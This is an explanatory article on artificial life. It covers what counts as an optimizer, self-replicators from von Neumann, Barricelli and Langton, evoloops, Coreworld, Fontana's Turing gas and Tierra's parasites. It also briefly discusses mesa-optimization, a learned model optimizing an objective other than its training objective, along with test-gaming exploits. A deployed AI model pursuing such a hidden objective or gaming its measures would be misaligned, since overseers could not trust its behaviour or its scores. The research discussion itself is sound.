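# What artificial life experiments show about emergent optimizers in simple simulated physics

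## What counts as an optimizer in a simulated world

Researchers in artificial life build small simulated worlds with fixed rules and watch what arises in them. The worlds may be grids of cells, collections of short computer programs, or spaces where jointed bodies move under simulated gravity. Some have produced structures that copy themselves, improve over many generations, or pass a test in a way its designer never intended. These structures have little in common, so if all of them are called "optimizers", readers can easily mistake a result about one kind for a result about another.

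The rules and materials of a simulated world make up its substrate. Two substrates are enough to introduce the main ideas.

### A grid and a soup

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, which all update at once by the same local rule. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Its grid is square and infinite, and every cell is either live or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead in the next generation. There is no player, no score and no chance, so the starting arrangement settles everything that follows. Three small patterns matter here (O marks a live cell):

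```
Block       Glider       Eater

OO          .O.          OO..
OO          ..O          O.O.
            OOO          ..O.
                         ..OO
```

The block never changes. Each of its live cells touches the other three and so survives, and no dead cell beside it touches more than two live cells, so no new cells are born. The glider changes shape at every step and returns to its original shape after four generations, one cell further along a diagonal. The eater also stays unchanged until something hits it. If a glider arrives along the right path, the glider disappears and the eater is whole again four generations later, according to the *Eater 1* entry in LifeWiki, an enthusiasts' encyclopedia of Life patterns.

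A program soup is a population of short programs that can read and overwrite one another when they run. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) typically used 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In each interaction, the computer picks two programs, joins them end to end into a 128-byte tape, and runs the tape from its first byte. Ten byte values are commands. Four of them move one of two "heads" left or right along the tape, two raise or lower the byte under the first head by one, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. The run stops at the end of the tape, at an unmatched loop marker, or after reading 8,192 characters. The computer then cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.

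Instructions and data share the tape, so a program can overwrite its neighbour or itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write the simplest kind of copying as a chemical reaction, S + F → 2S, where S is the copying program and F, the "food", is whatever program it meets. One copier from their soup is a loop in which one head reads rightward through the copier while the other writes leftward through the neighbour. The copy comes out backwards, but it matches the original because the copier is a palindrome. The experimenters set no fitness function, which is a score that decides which programs reproduce.

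### Four things under one word

A *self-replicator* is a pattern or program that causes more working copies of itself to appear. Spreading alone doesn't qualify, since red dye spreads throughout water and nobody would call it a self-replicating organism (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová 2025, *Self-replication and Computational Universality*). For self-replication in a cellular automaton, the paper requires at least that some bounded pattern goes through changes of its own for two or more steps and produces arbitrarily many copies that go through the same changes.

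Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, directly test whether a program from a soup copies itself. They place the program beside 64 bytes of random noise and run the pair. They then take whatever is now in the noise's place, put it beside fresh noise, and run that pair, continuing this way for five runs in total. They do this along nine separate branches. The score, from 0 to 64, reflects how many bytes agree across the final tapes and with the original program, and a program that scores 48 or more counts as a self-replicator. The threshold is below 64 because some bytes in a working self-replicator do nothing.

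A *lineage adapted by selection* is a line of ancestors and descendants in which inherited changes have accumulated because they helped their carriers reproduce. To identify one, an experimenter has to put ancestor and descendant in the same surroundings, find that the descendant leaves more copies or scores higher, and trace the advantage to the inherited changes. The lineage has improved, but any single member may run the same fixed routine for its whole life. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this distinction with a bottle cap, which is a product of optimization because a human designer searched among possible caps for one that holds water in, even though the cap does no searching itself.

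An *exploit* is a behaviour that gains score or copies through a flaw in the simulator, the measure or the test. The replicator test just described has a small one. Knierim and colleagues describe a program made of two alternating byte values with a four-byte copier near the front. Each run shifts the program along by two positions. Because the filler looks the same after this shift, 56 of the 64 bytes still match and the program scores well above the threshold. But after enough runs, the copier wraps around the end of the tape and is destroyed. The evidence for an exploit is that the score stays high when the property it should measure is absent, and that fixing the flaw, here perhaps with a longer chain of runs, removes the advantage.

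An *inner optimizer* is an individual that itself searches, learns or steers during its lifetime. This is the hardest of the four to demonstrate, and researchers have looked for it in individuals' behavior and in their internal workings.

An observer can test an individual by changing what its actions do and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in roughly this way, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching it as before, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, in most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training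 by reward), the training process adapts, but the policy generally does not once it is frozen.

One way to identify an optimizer is to look inside it for the search itself. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a neural network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The network was given no model of the game to plan with. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to read off, from the network's internal activity at each square, the direction in which it would next step onto that square or push a box off it. Across the board, these readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network dropped some that turned out not to work. The researchers then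 altered the internal activity behind these readings, and the network's play followed the altered plan. This last step matters most, because without it the routes might have been a by-product that didn't influence the network's play.

The two approaches can give different results for the same individual. A frozen Sokoban network makes a new plan for each board, but if the "up" command began to move the player down, the network would probably keep playing as if nothing had changed.

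Researchers also disagree about how broad the term should be. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that this leaves out *control*, as in a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path and corrects it from sensor readings without comparing alternatives. A chess program does both, because it steers one real game by searching through many imagined ones. "Inner optimizer" as defined above covers both search and control, so anyone who claims to have found one needs to specify which kind, because a thermostat-like feedback loop is a much weaker finding than a planner.

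Hubinger and colleagues coined the term *mesa-optimization* for when training in machine learning produces a model that is itself an optimizer, in their sense of internal search. The programmers specify only the training objective, so the trained model may optimize for a different one.

None of the other three things (self-replication, adaptation and exploits) implies an inner optimizer. The palindromic copier runs the same loop whatever lies next to it and makes no comparisons. In an adapted lineage, alternatives are tried across the population over generations, which can produce individuals that don't try alternatives themselves. Hubinger and colleagues use plants as their example and say that most organisms carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, with humans among the exceptions. The shifting program exploits its test through an accident of its layout, and nothing in it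 represents the test. The implication also fails in the other direction, since the Sokoban network plans but has never copied itself.

### Optimization without an optimizer

Reading plans out of a neural network is feasible partly because its builders know where the network begins and ends. A cellular automaton is just a grid, with no boundary marked around an optimizer, so it helps to define optimization by the behaviour of the whole system. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system this way, as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

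A ball in a valley counts as an optimizer because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts and however it is nudged. A computer that finds the square root of two by repeated correction also counts, because it will still reach the right answer if someone overwrites its estimate partway through. A satellite does not count, since a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A capped bottle of water does not count either. Water that starts inside stays inside, but the target is then no smaller than the basin of states that lead to it, and a drop that gets out has no tendency to return.

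Flint measures such systems partly by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large those disturbances can be, and their retargetability, meaning whether a tiny change would send them to a different target. A robot that moves a vase is highly retargetable, because changing a few memory cells gives it another destination. No comparably small change makes a ball roll to another spot. A tree is robust, since it grows back after losing branches or even its trunk, but it is only moderately retargetable, because giving it leaves of another shape would require editing the DNA in all its cells. *The ground of optimization* also notes that natural selection may explain how the seed came to exist but does not drive this one tree towards its full height.

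The definition is deliberately broad, and some later writers find it too broad. Kenton and colleagues note that it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is the environment. Flint would reply that for a tree the question has no answer. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system can compensate for disturbances and return to a stable state without anticipation, and that this falls short of agency in a strong sense. One proposed repair is to count only systems that a flow of energy keeps far from equilibrium, which excludes the ball. But *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) points out that this also excludes Lenia, which has no explicit energy. Lenia is a cellular automaton with smoothly varying states, and its patterns meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness. Whether the shape of a basin of attraction is enough to measure goal-directedness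 remains an open question there.

### Robustness on a Life board

Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna made Flint's idea exact for the Game of Life in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). They call any complete state of the board a *pattern*. The thing under study is a pattern p with finitely many live cells. Its surroundings, the *context* c, are also a pattern, since in Life both consist of the same stuff. A *mask* m marks the cells that p is to fill, by default its live cells and a border one cell wide. Putting p into c is *instantiation*, and the resulting board, c(p), follows cell by cell:

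c(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) where m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) everywhere else.

A target P is a set of boards, and C is a set of contexts. **A pattern p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in C, the board that starts as c(p) reaches P at some step.** Disturbances are included in the contexts. For example, to test whether a pattern survives a collision at generation 100, C can include a context with a glider timed to arrive then.

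The first example is the block, with P defined as the single board that contains only the block in its original place. With nothing else around, the block trivially meets the definition at step zero. LifeWiki's *Collisions of a glider with common objects* lists six outcomes, apart from mirror images, when a glider hits a block, and none of them leaves the block where it was. In one, the block ends up shifted, so that collision would count as a success if P included a lone block anywhere. Kumar and Krakovna liken the block to the bottle cap and do not count it as an optimizing system.

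On an otherwise empty board in Conway's Game of Life, a glider keeps meeting the condition "there is a glider somewhere on the board", but only because it repeats its shape. A collision can redirect it, and like a satellite knocked out of its orbit, it has no tendency to return to its old course.

The eater counts as an optimizing system if P is the board with the eater alone and C is the set of boards with gliders approaching along the right path. The boards in C start out different, but after a real collision they all end in the same state. C is very narrow, however. LifeWiki lists 56 ways for a glider to strike an eater, and only one is marked "glider eaten"; most of the others wreck the eater or turn it into something else. A larger pattern, *eater2* in the Life Lexicon, is more robust for the same kind of target because it can absorb gliders on four adjacent paths. Neither pattern has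 a sensor, a memory or any means of comparing options, so an optimizing system need not contain an inner optimizer. Kumar and Krakovna imagine a "mobile eater" that would travel about the board removing other patterns, and Flint has asked whether a small pattern could control a large Life board.

Kumar and Krakovna also found a flaw in their first criterion. They had counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few scattered live cells die at once and leave it empty again. But stray cells die the same way in the empty space around a block or any other finite pattern, so every finite pattern qualified. They amended the post and called that result "not very interesting". A reader suggested in reply that regions of the board that never affect one another should count as separate systems, which would at least stop a pattern from qualifying because of events far away from it.

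A deeper gap is that *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* leaves open how to measure the size of C or P. Size matters because a system looks more like an optimizer as C grows and P shrinks, and any pattern is robust for a large enough P. Possible measures of P include the number of boards in the set, the number of live cells, the area they occupy, and the length of the set's shortest description. Simply counting contexts doesn't work for C. A single glider can start at any distance from an eater, so one path already gives infinitely many contexts, and counting can't distinguish that set from the contexts for four paths.

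Retargetability has the same gap. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some "small" change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal, with the same set of contexts for every goal. A glider gun can be turned to fire its stream of gliders into any quarter of the board. A Life pattern that works as a general-purpose computer will produce a different output if its input is changed. The computer suggests a tension between robustness and retargetability, because surroundings that can alter its input can also divert it from its original goal.

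Finally, the mask separates the pattern from its surroundings only when the run starts, and doesn't track where the pattern is later. This hardly matters for an eater, but it does for anything more lifelike. As Biehl, Ikegami and Polani explain in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, an organism moves, replaces its own material, and occupies different places in different possible histories, so no fixed set of cells can represent it. An experimenter who reports that an individual in such a world steered towards a target therefore also needs a rule for identifying that individual's cells at each step.

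## Designed replicators and Barricelli's spontaneous ones, 1948–1999

The first pattern designed to copy itself predates the Game of Life and is far larger than that game's blocks, gliders and eaters, which never copy themselves. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann was looking for a rigorous way to study self-copying machines. Another mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam, suggested placing them on a grid of cells, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Von Neumann set aside the chemistry of living things and asked what kind of logical organization is enough for a machine to reproduce itself.

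### Von Neumann's constructor

His cellular automaton has 29 states, and a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours. In it he designed a *universal constructor*, a machine that builds whatever machine its tape describes. *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (Langton, 1984) explains that the constructor first reads the tape as a list of instructions and builds the machine in an empty part of the grid. It then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. If the tape describes the constructor itself, the result is a second constructor with its own tape, which can repeat the process.

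The constructor has to both follow the description on its tape and copy it. If it only followed the instructions, its offspring would have no tape and couldn't reproduce. Adding a description of the tape to the tape doesn't help, because the longer tape would need a longer description, without end. Copying the tape without interpreting it avoids this regress. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy for their offspring. Von Neumann drew this distinction before anyone discovered the structure of DNA, as Cotler and colleagues point out.

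For decades the machine existed only on paper. Von Neumann's colleague Arthur Burks completed the design and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death. Estimates of its size run from 50,000 to 200,000 cells, and in 1984 Langton knew of nobody who had run it. The documentation of Golly, a program for running cellular automata, dates the first working version to 1994. That version used three extra states so that signals could cross.

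The constructor grew out of the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can do any computation that any other Turing machine can, given the right program on its tape. According to Langton, von Neumann reasoned that if a biochemical machine can reproduce, then reproduction is an algorithm, so some Turing machine must be able to perform it. His constructor is a universal Turing machine that can also build, and it reproduces when given its own description. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann also wanted universality because he hoped for machines that would do useful work besides reproducing, and whose work could become more complex as they evolved.

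Universal computation does not guarantee self-replication. A Turing machine only writes symbols on a tape, whereas von Neumann's constructor also makes new heads to read new tapes, which his 29-state rule allows because he designed it to. It was still natural to assume that one implied the other. People believed, for example, that the Game of Life contained self-replicators because it can host a universal computer. A counterexample, a rule that supports universal computation but not self-replication, appeared only in 2025.

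### Barricelli's numbers

Von Neumann first presented his automaton publicly in the last of four lectures at Princeton between 2 and 5 March 1953. That same week, also in Princeton, the mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli began an experiment to see whether a replicator would form without anyone designing it. At 10:38 p.m. on 3 March, he seeded the memory of the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study with random numbers, which he got by drawing cards from a shuffled deck, according to Dyson in *Barricelli's Universe*.

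Barricelli published his report in Italian in 1954, in a journal that closed ten years later, and it remained obscure. An English translation, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, appeared in October 2026 with a commentary by Taylor and Bianchi (2026), *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*. They write that Barricelli's paper is, to their knowledge, the first publication on experiments in artificial life.

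The world is a row of squares, each of which is empty or holds a whole number. Barricelli, in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, an English account from 1961, gives these rules for producing the next row:

- A number *n* moves *n* squares to the right, or to the left if it is negative.
- If the square it moves to held a different number *m* in the old row, a second copy of *n* appears *m* squares from where *n* started. If that square also held a different number, the same rule applies again.
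- If two equal numbers land on one square, one remains. If two different numbers do, the simplest version of the rules leaves the square empty.

A 1 by itself moves one square to the right in each generation and never multiplies. But suppose there is a 1 in square 0 and a −1 in square 1. The 1 moves to square 1, which held −1, so a second 1 appears one square to the left of its starting point, in square −1. The −1 moves to square 0, which held 1, so a second −1 appears in square 2. One pair has become two, and another round of the same steps gives three:

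```
square         -2   -1    0    1    2    3

generation 0    .    .    1   -1    .    .
generation 1    .    1   -1    1   -1    .
generation 2    1   -1    1   -1    1   -1
```

In generation 2, squares 0 and 1 each receive the same number twice, so nothing is lost.

These rules can rearrange numbers but never create new ones, so to get mutations, Barricelli changed what happens when different numbers collide. Under one of his rules, if the square where they collide was empty in the old row, a new number appears there. Its size is the distance between the nearest numbers on either side in the old row, and it is positive if those two have the same sign and negative otherwise. For example, suppose a 3 in square 0 and a −4 in square 7 both move to square 3. They were seven squares apart and had opposite signs, so the new number is −7.

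Barricelli started one experiment from a row of 1s, −1s and empty squares chosen by tossing two coins. Within 100 generations of 80 squares each, several patterns had formed that copied themselves as units, including the 1, −1 pair. He called such patterns "symbioorganisms". One was a parasite. Alone, it lost its numbers one by one until none remained, but among 1, −1 pairs it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed them. Other patterns could repair themselves. When Barricelli randomly deleted a large share of the numbers from five neighbouring copies of a pattern, the copies together restored it within a few generations, although none could have done so alone.

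Replicators formed readily in Barricelli's computer runs, which used rows of 512 numbers and lasted more than 5,000 generations, but evolution kept stalling. Usually one simple pattern took over the whole row within a few hundred generations, which ended the collisions and therefore the mutations. Under some other mutation rules the row fell into disorder, apparently because a parasite had used up its hosts and starved. Barricelli got evolution going again by using different mutation rules in different stretches of the row and by swapping blocks of 50 to 100 numbers between parallel runs. He admitted that he didn't fully understand why this worked, and later attempts usually failed unless he returned to the same combination of rules.

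Barricelli also tested whether the patterns had improved. He put a pattern from generation 5,000 in the same row as a related one from generation 1,800, under the conditions in which both had evolved. By generation 24 of the contest, the pattern from generation 1,800 had disappeared. In two further contests, the pattern with the longer history also won. This is good evidence that selection had adapted the lineage, though Barricelli reports only one run of each contest and doesn't trace the advantage to particular numbers. In later work he had competing patterns play a board game called TacTix, with their numbers encoding the strategy and the winner reproducing. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) reports that their play improved over the generations.

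Barricelli's observations have held up so far. In *Barricelli translation and commentary submitted*, Taylor (2026) reports rewriting the simulation in C++ and regenerating the figures from the 1954 paper. Ashford and colleagues report their own replications.

Barricelli's claims went well beyond these observations. He held that mutation and selection alone can't explain how complex organisms arise, and that simple replicators must first join in symbiosis, as he thought genes had done. His evidence was a comparison with an earlier set of rules, under which each number copied itself without help from others. Those numbers mutated and competed but never became anything more than single numbers. The comparison shows that mutual dependence made a difference in this world, but not that it is necessary in general. Nor did the dependence emerge during the runs, because Barricelli had written it into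 the rule for copying. He also concluded that this kind of symbiosis has probably occurred on every planet with enough interconnected self-catalysing reactions. The runs contain no chemistry, so they can't be used to estimate how likely that is. He did not claim that his numbers were alive.

### Loops that copy and loops that evolve

Most later work on cellular automata followed von Neumann and started from designed replicators. Researchers generally required a self-reproducing pattern to be a universal constructor, to exclude trivial cases. Langton's example of a trivial case is a grid where a cell turns on if an odd number of cells among itself and its four neighbours are on. A single "on" cell soon becomes five separate ones, but the rule alone produces the copies. Langton objected that the requirement was too strict, since no known organism is a universal constructor. He proposed instead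 that a pattern should direct its own copying and use its stored information in von Neumann's two ways, as instructions and as data.

Langton's loop meets this standard with 8 states and 86 non-empty cells:

```
 22222222
2170140142
2022222202
272    212
212    212
202    212
272    212
21222222122222
207107107111112
 2222222222222
```

The 2s form the walls of a channel filled with 1s. Each signal is a 7 or a 4 followed by a 0, and the signals travel anticlockwise around the channel. Where an arm branches off at the lower right, each signal splits into two copies. One keeps circulating, and the other travels down the arm. Each 7 that reaches the tip lengthens the arm by one cell, and two 4s in a row make it turn left. The loop's six 7s and two 4s build one side and one corner, so four rounds of the same signals build the whole square offspring.

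The arm then runs into itself and fuses, forming a new loop that already contains a set of signals. Signals that collide at the join produce two more signals. One cuts the connection to the parent, and the other starts a new arm on the offspring. After 151 steps there are two loops. The signals serve as data when the branch point copies them and as instructions when the tip of the arm carries them out.

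If the space where a loop would build its next copy is occupied, the loop withdraws its arm and loses its signals. A colony therefore grows like a coral reef, with live loops around the edge and empty ones in the middle. All the live loops are identical, and nothing in the system produces variants, so the colony grows without evolving.

Hiroki Sayama changed this with the evoloop, described in *A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop* (1999). It has nine states, the ninth of which dissolves loops. This state appears when cells meet in a combination that doesn't occur in normal copying, most often because of crowding, then spreads through the connected structure and frees some of the space. The rule contains no random mutation. Variants appear when loops collide while copying and the damage alters the sequence of signals that the offspring receives. Like Barricelli, Sayama set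 no fitness function.

Small loops win. They take less time to copy, and populations usually end up with only the smallest loops that can reproduce, which have sides of length 4. Early observers concluded that evoloops could do little more than shrink. But Salzberg, Antony and Sayama, in *Complex Genetic Evolution of Self-Replicating Loops* (2004), recorded every birth and death and found many distinct kinds of loop within each size. For loops of size *n*, the number of signal sequences that can reproduce is

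(2*n* − 2)! / (*n*! (*n* − 2)!)

which is 15 for size 4 and more than two billion for size 18.

Salzberg and colleagues ran contests between all fifteen kinds of size-4 loop and found that some survived clearly better than others. In a run that started from a size-8 loop, size-4 loops took over, and then better-surviving kinds of size-4 loop replaced weaker ones, so selection continued after size stopped mattering. They suggest that the winners form denser colonies, but this is less certain because the correlation between survival and density is 0.67 when density is estimated from the first 2,000 steps and only 0.27 to 0.42 for the three other periods they tried.

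They also found that certain stretches of signals never change in any lineage that keeps reproducing. By inserting a long stretch of this kind, they kept the loops in one population at size 15 or larger, where being slightly smaller brings less of an advantage. The leading kind of loop then kept changing for more than six million steps, and 58 self-replicating kinds appeared before the population died out. Here, too, evolution continued only after the experimenters intervened. An evoloop only carries out the signals it inherited and doesn't search for better ones, however well adapted it is.

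Langton and Sayama both placed their first loop by hand, though later experimenters found rules under which loops form from random starts.

### Universal computation without replication

Langton's loop showed that a pattern can replicate without being a universal computer. In 2025 Cotler and colleagues settled the converse question, whether a rule that supports universal computation must also support replication. Their answer depends on what it means for a grid to compute. Someone has to translate the input into cells and the resulting cells back into an answer. Without limits, these translations could do all the computing, and a trivial grid would pass for a computer. Cotler and colleagues therefore limit how much computing the translations may do, and they distinguish two kinds of universality.

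An automaton is *locally universal* if it can run a universal Turing machine inside a bounded region, which may grow as the machine uses more tape. It is *globally universal* if it can imitate every other automaton with the same number of dimensions or fewer, across the whole infinite grid, while keeping local interactions local. Global universality implies local universality, because the automata it can imitate include one that runs a universal Turing machine. Local universality does not imply global universality, because some reversible automata, which can be run backwards as well as forwards, can run a universal Turing machine but can't imitate an irreversible automaton.

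For replication, Cotler and colleagues use only their minimal condition, which is that a bounded, changing pattern multiplies without limit. This leaves out much of what people might want from a replicator, but it suits a negative result because an automaton that fails it will also fail any stricter condition.

The counterexample is a one-dimensional automaton in which Turing machine heads move along a shared tape. In an initial version, heads can communicate by meeting or by leaving symbols for one another. Cotler and colleagues then prevent both by making heads halt when they come close to each other or reach a cell marked by another head. Each head marks every cell it leaves with an arrow pointing in the direction it went. All the arrows in a head's own territory therefore point towards it, so an arrow pointing away from it must belong to another head.

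These "non-talking heads" can still compute anything, because a single head with the right rule table and a clear tape is a universal Turing machine. It can even write out a complete description of itself, but the description does nothing without a head to read it. A head can't make new heads, and it can't use others already on the tape because it has no way to pass them information. So no changing pattern can multiply without limit.

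A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code, and one can be written in any general-purpose programming language. By the same distinction, quines don't support the old belief, because they reproduce their text but not the computer that runs it.

The full result is a strict hierarchy. Call a pattern a *universal self-replicator* if it can both copy itself and perform any computation, as von Neumann's constructor can. Then

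globally universal ⊊ supports universal self-replicators ⊊ locally universal

where ⊊ means that every automaton of the kind on the left is also of the kind on the right, but not the other way round. The first inclusion holds because a globally universal automaton can imitate von Neumann's entire grid, including the replicator in it. For one-dimensional automata, Cotler and colleagues first had to show that universal self-replicators exist there at all. They changed von Neumann's design so that it builds its offspring directly beside it. The whole process then fits in a strip of fixed height, which a one-dimensional automaton with more states can encode. The inclusion is strict because some reversible automata support universal self-replicators without being globally universal. The non-talking heads make the second inclusion strict.

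The old belief is false as a general law, although its conclusion is correct for the Game of Life, which is globally universal. The question is open for Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with only two states. Cotler and colleagues prove that it is locally universal and conjecture that it supports universal self-replicators. They built their counterexample specifically to prevent replication, so it doesn't indicate how common such automata are. The hierarchy also doesn't answer Barricelli's question of whether replicators form without a designer, since an automaton may support a replicator that would almost never arise from a random start.

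Replication is easier in worlds made of computer programs because, as Cotler and colleagues note, the machine that runs the programs already serves as von Neumann's constructor. A program only has to copy its own text into memory that the machine will run, and the copy works at once.

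## Copying programs and their parasites, 1984–1996

Core War is a game in which players write programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, and the last program running wins. A. K. Dewdney presented it in *Scientific American* in 1984. The computer's memory is a ring of cells, typically 8,000, and each cell holds one instruction. The machine runs one instruction from each program in turn, and any program can read, run or overwrite any cell (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Red Queen*). A program that reaches a cell marked DAT (data) crashes, so a common strategy is to scatter DATs through memory for opponents to hit. Other programs scan for an enemy before attacking, or copy themselves to several places.

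The simplest copier in Core War is a single instruction, `MOV 0, 1`, which copies itself into the next cell. The machine then runs that copy, which copies itself into the cell after it, and so on around the ring. This leaves a trail of copies, but only the one at the front is running. For a copy to run alongside its original, the program needs a second *process*, which is a pointer to the next instruction to run. The instruction SPL (split) starts one.

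### Coreworld

Steen Rasmussen's group, working in Denmark and at Los Alamos, turned Core War into an experiment without players, which became known as Coreworld. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) kept the game's ten basic instructions but filled a ring of 3,584 cells with random instructions and added a local energy supply. Running an instruction uses one unit of energy, which has to come from nearby cells. Each cell regains a tenth of a unit per update in the "desert" setting and half a unit in the "jungle" setting. Copied instructions sometimes mutate, and new processes start at random places. At most 220 processes can run at once.

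Random code on its own produced little. Most processes ended up in loops or stuck on single instructions that jump to themselves. In one jungle run, 212 of the 220 processes were stuck in this way after 435,000 updates.

More happened when the group placed a working replicator called MICE in the random code. MICE, an eight-instruction program by Chip Wendell, had won the first Core War tournament. It stops replicating if any one of its instructions changes, so noise soon destroyed it. But some of the damaged copies still contained a loop that copied a single instruction repeatedly, and these loops filled long stretches of memory. In some jungle runs, a mixture of MOV and SPL instructions then took over. After about 100,000 updates of one run, there were more than 800 copies of each, and losing any one instruction made little difference. The MOVs mostly copied other MOVs and SPLs, while the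 SPLs started processes that ran them.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues later described two separate Coreworld results: a frequent takeover by a two-instruction replicator and the extinction of a more complex one that the experimenters had seeded. In the 1989 report, these are stages of the same runs, and the takeover grew out of the seeded replicator's remains. Rasmussen and colleagues admit that they partly designed the first stage, though they believed that a suitably biased random start would also work. The MOV–SPL mixture that took over doesn't make true copies of itself. It spreads by merging with whatever it meets, and they compare it to a network of chemical reactions that produce one another's ingredients. The outcome also depended heavily on chance. One jungle run ended with more than 2,800 copies of an instruction that only compares two values, and in others almost all activity stopped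 once MOV had nearly died out.

### The Turing gas

Walter Fontana, also at Los Alamos, did without memory cells and processes altogether. In Fontana (1990), in *Functional Self-organization in Complex Systems*, the objects are functions that take a function as input and return a function. A fixed number of them form a "Turing gas". Two collide at random, and one acts on the other:

f + g → f + g + f(g)

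Both functions remain, and the computer adds the result to them. It then erases one function at random to keep the total constant. It also stops calculations that run too long and discards results that could never act on anything.

Such a gas often fills up with the identity function, i, which returns its input unchanged. When one identity function acts on another, the result is a third:

i + i → 3i

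When the identity function acts on a function g, it produces another g, so it copies other functions as readily as itself. Its advantage appears once it is common. Most functions produce something different when applied to copies of themselves, so a gas full of one such function changes, but identity functions applied to each other produce only more identity functions. Random erasure can remove any other functions that remain, and after that no collision can make anything new.

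Fontana could exclude this trivial kind of replication by ignoring every collision that produced a copy of either function involved. A set of functions that make one another can still persist. One of Fontana's examples is a ring in which each function, applied to itself, gives the next, and the last gives the first. No function in the ring copies itself, but any single survivor can rebuild the whole set. In later work, Fontana and Buss report that self-maintaining organizations arise in their system without any appeal to natural selection.

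### Tierra's machine

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted programs that would copy themselves and evolve. Core War programs could replicate, but almost any random change broke them. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* attributes this brittleness to the language. Core War has only about ten commands, but each comes with numbers and ways of interpreting them, which makes roughly 10¹¹ different instructions. Ray designed a simulated computer, Tierra, with only 32 instructions and no numbers in them. To get a 4, a program has to set a counter to zero, flip its lowest bit to get 1, and double it twice.

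Tierra's programs also jump around memory without using numerical addresses. Two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when run, and patterns of them serve as labels. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern. If there is none within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the jump fails. Ray modeled this scheme, *addressing by template*, on molecules that bind where their shapes fit. A label works wherever its program lies in memory, and the nearest match may be inside another program.

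The memory, or soup, usually holds about 60,000 instructions. An operating system manages it by these rules:

- Each program has its own block of memory and can reserve a second block for its offspring. Only the owner may write in a block, but any program may read it or run the code in it.
- Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns. If every turn has the same length, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying sooner. The experimenter can offset this by giving larger programs longer turns.
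- Once the soup is about 80% full, the system kills programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and errors such as failed jumps move a program up. Killing a program frees its memory but leaves its code there.
- Random bits flip, at a rate of about one per 10,000 instructions run. Copying adds further errors, about one per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result.

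Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor". Labels take up 48 of them. It is laid out like this, counting from 0:

```
 0-22   label 1111 (beginning)
        find both ends and subtract to get the size
23-39   label 1101
        reserve memory, call the copy routine,
        split off the offspring, repeat
40-74   label 1100 (copy routine)
        copy one instruction at a time until done
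75-79   label 1110 (end)
```

The ancestor runs 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. After the programs have run about 400,000 instructions in total, roughly 375 of them fill the soup, and the system starts killing some.

### Parasites and hyper-parasites

Changing one bit of the ancestor is enough to start a line of parasites. Instruction 42 is the third symbol in the label of the copy routine. If it flips from 0 to 1, that label changes from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and passes on only the first 45, so its offspring has no copy routine. It can still reproduce next to a complete program:

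1. It finds its own two ends, works out that its size is 45, and reserves that much memory.
2. It calls the label 1100. There is none in its own code, so its processor goes to the copy routine of a nearby host.
3. The processor runs the host's copy loop while still holding the parasite's location and size, so the loop copies the parasite.
4. The routine ends with a return instruction, which takes the processor back to the parasite's own code. There it splits off the offspring.

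The parasite harms its host by competing for space, since a 45-instruction program takes less time to copy than one of 80. It takes no processor time from the host, because it runs the host's code on its own processor. Ray found that the parasite couldn't reproduce when grown alone, but coexisted with the ancestor in cycles when the two were grown together. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls to host code fail, the errors move them up the queue for deletion, and they die. The hosts then recover. In most runs, parasites appeared within the first few million instructions.

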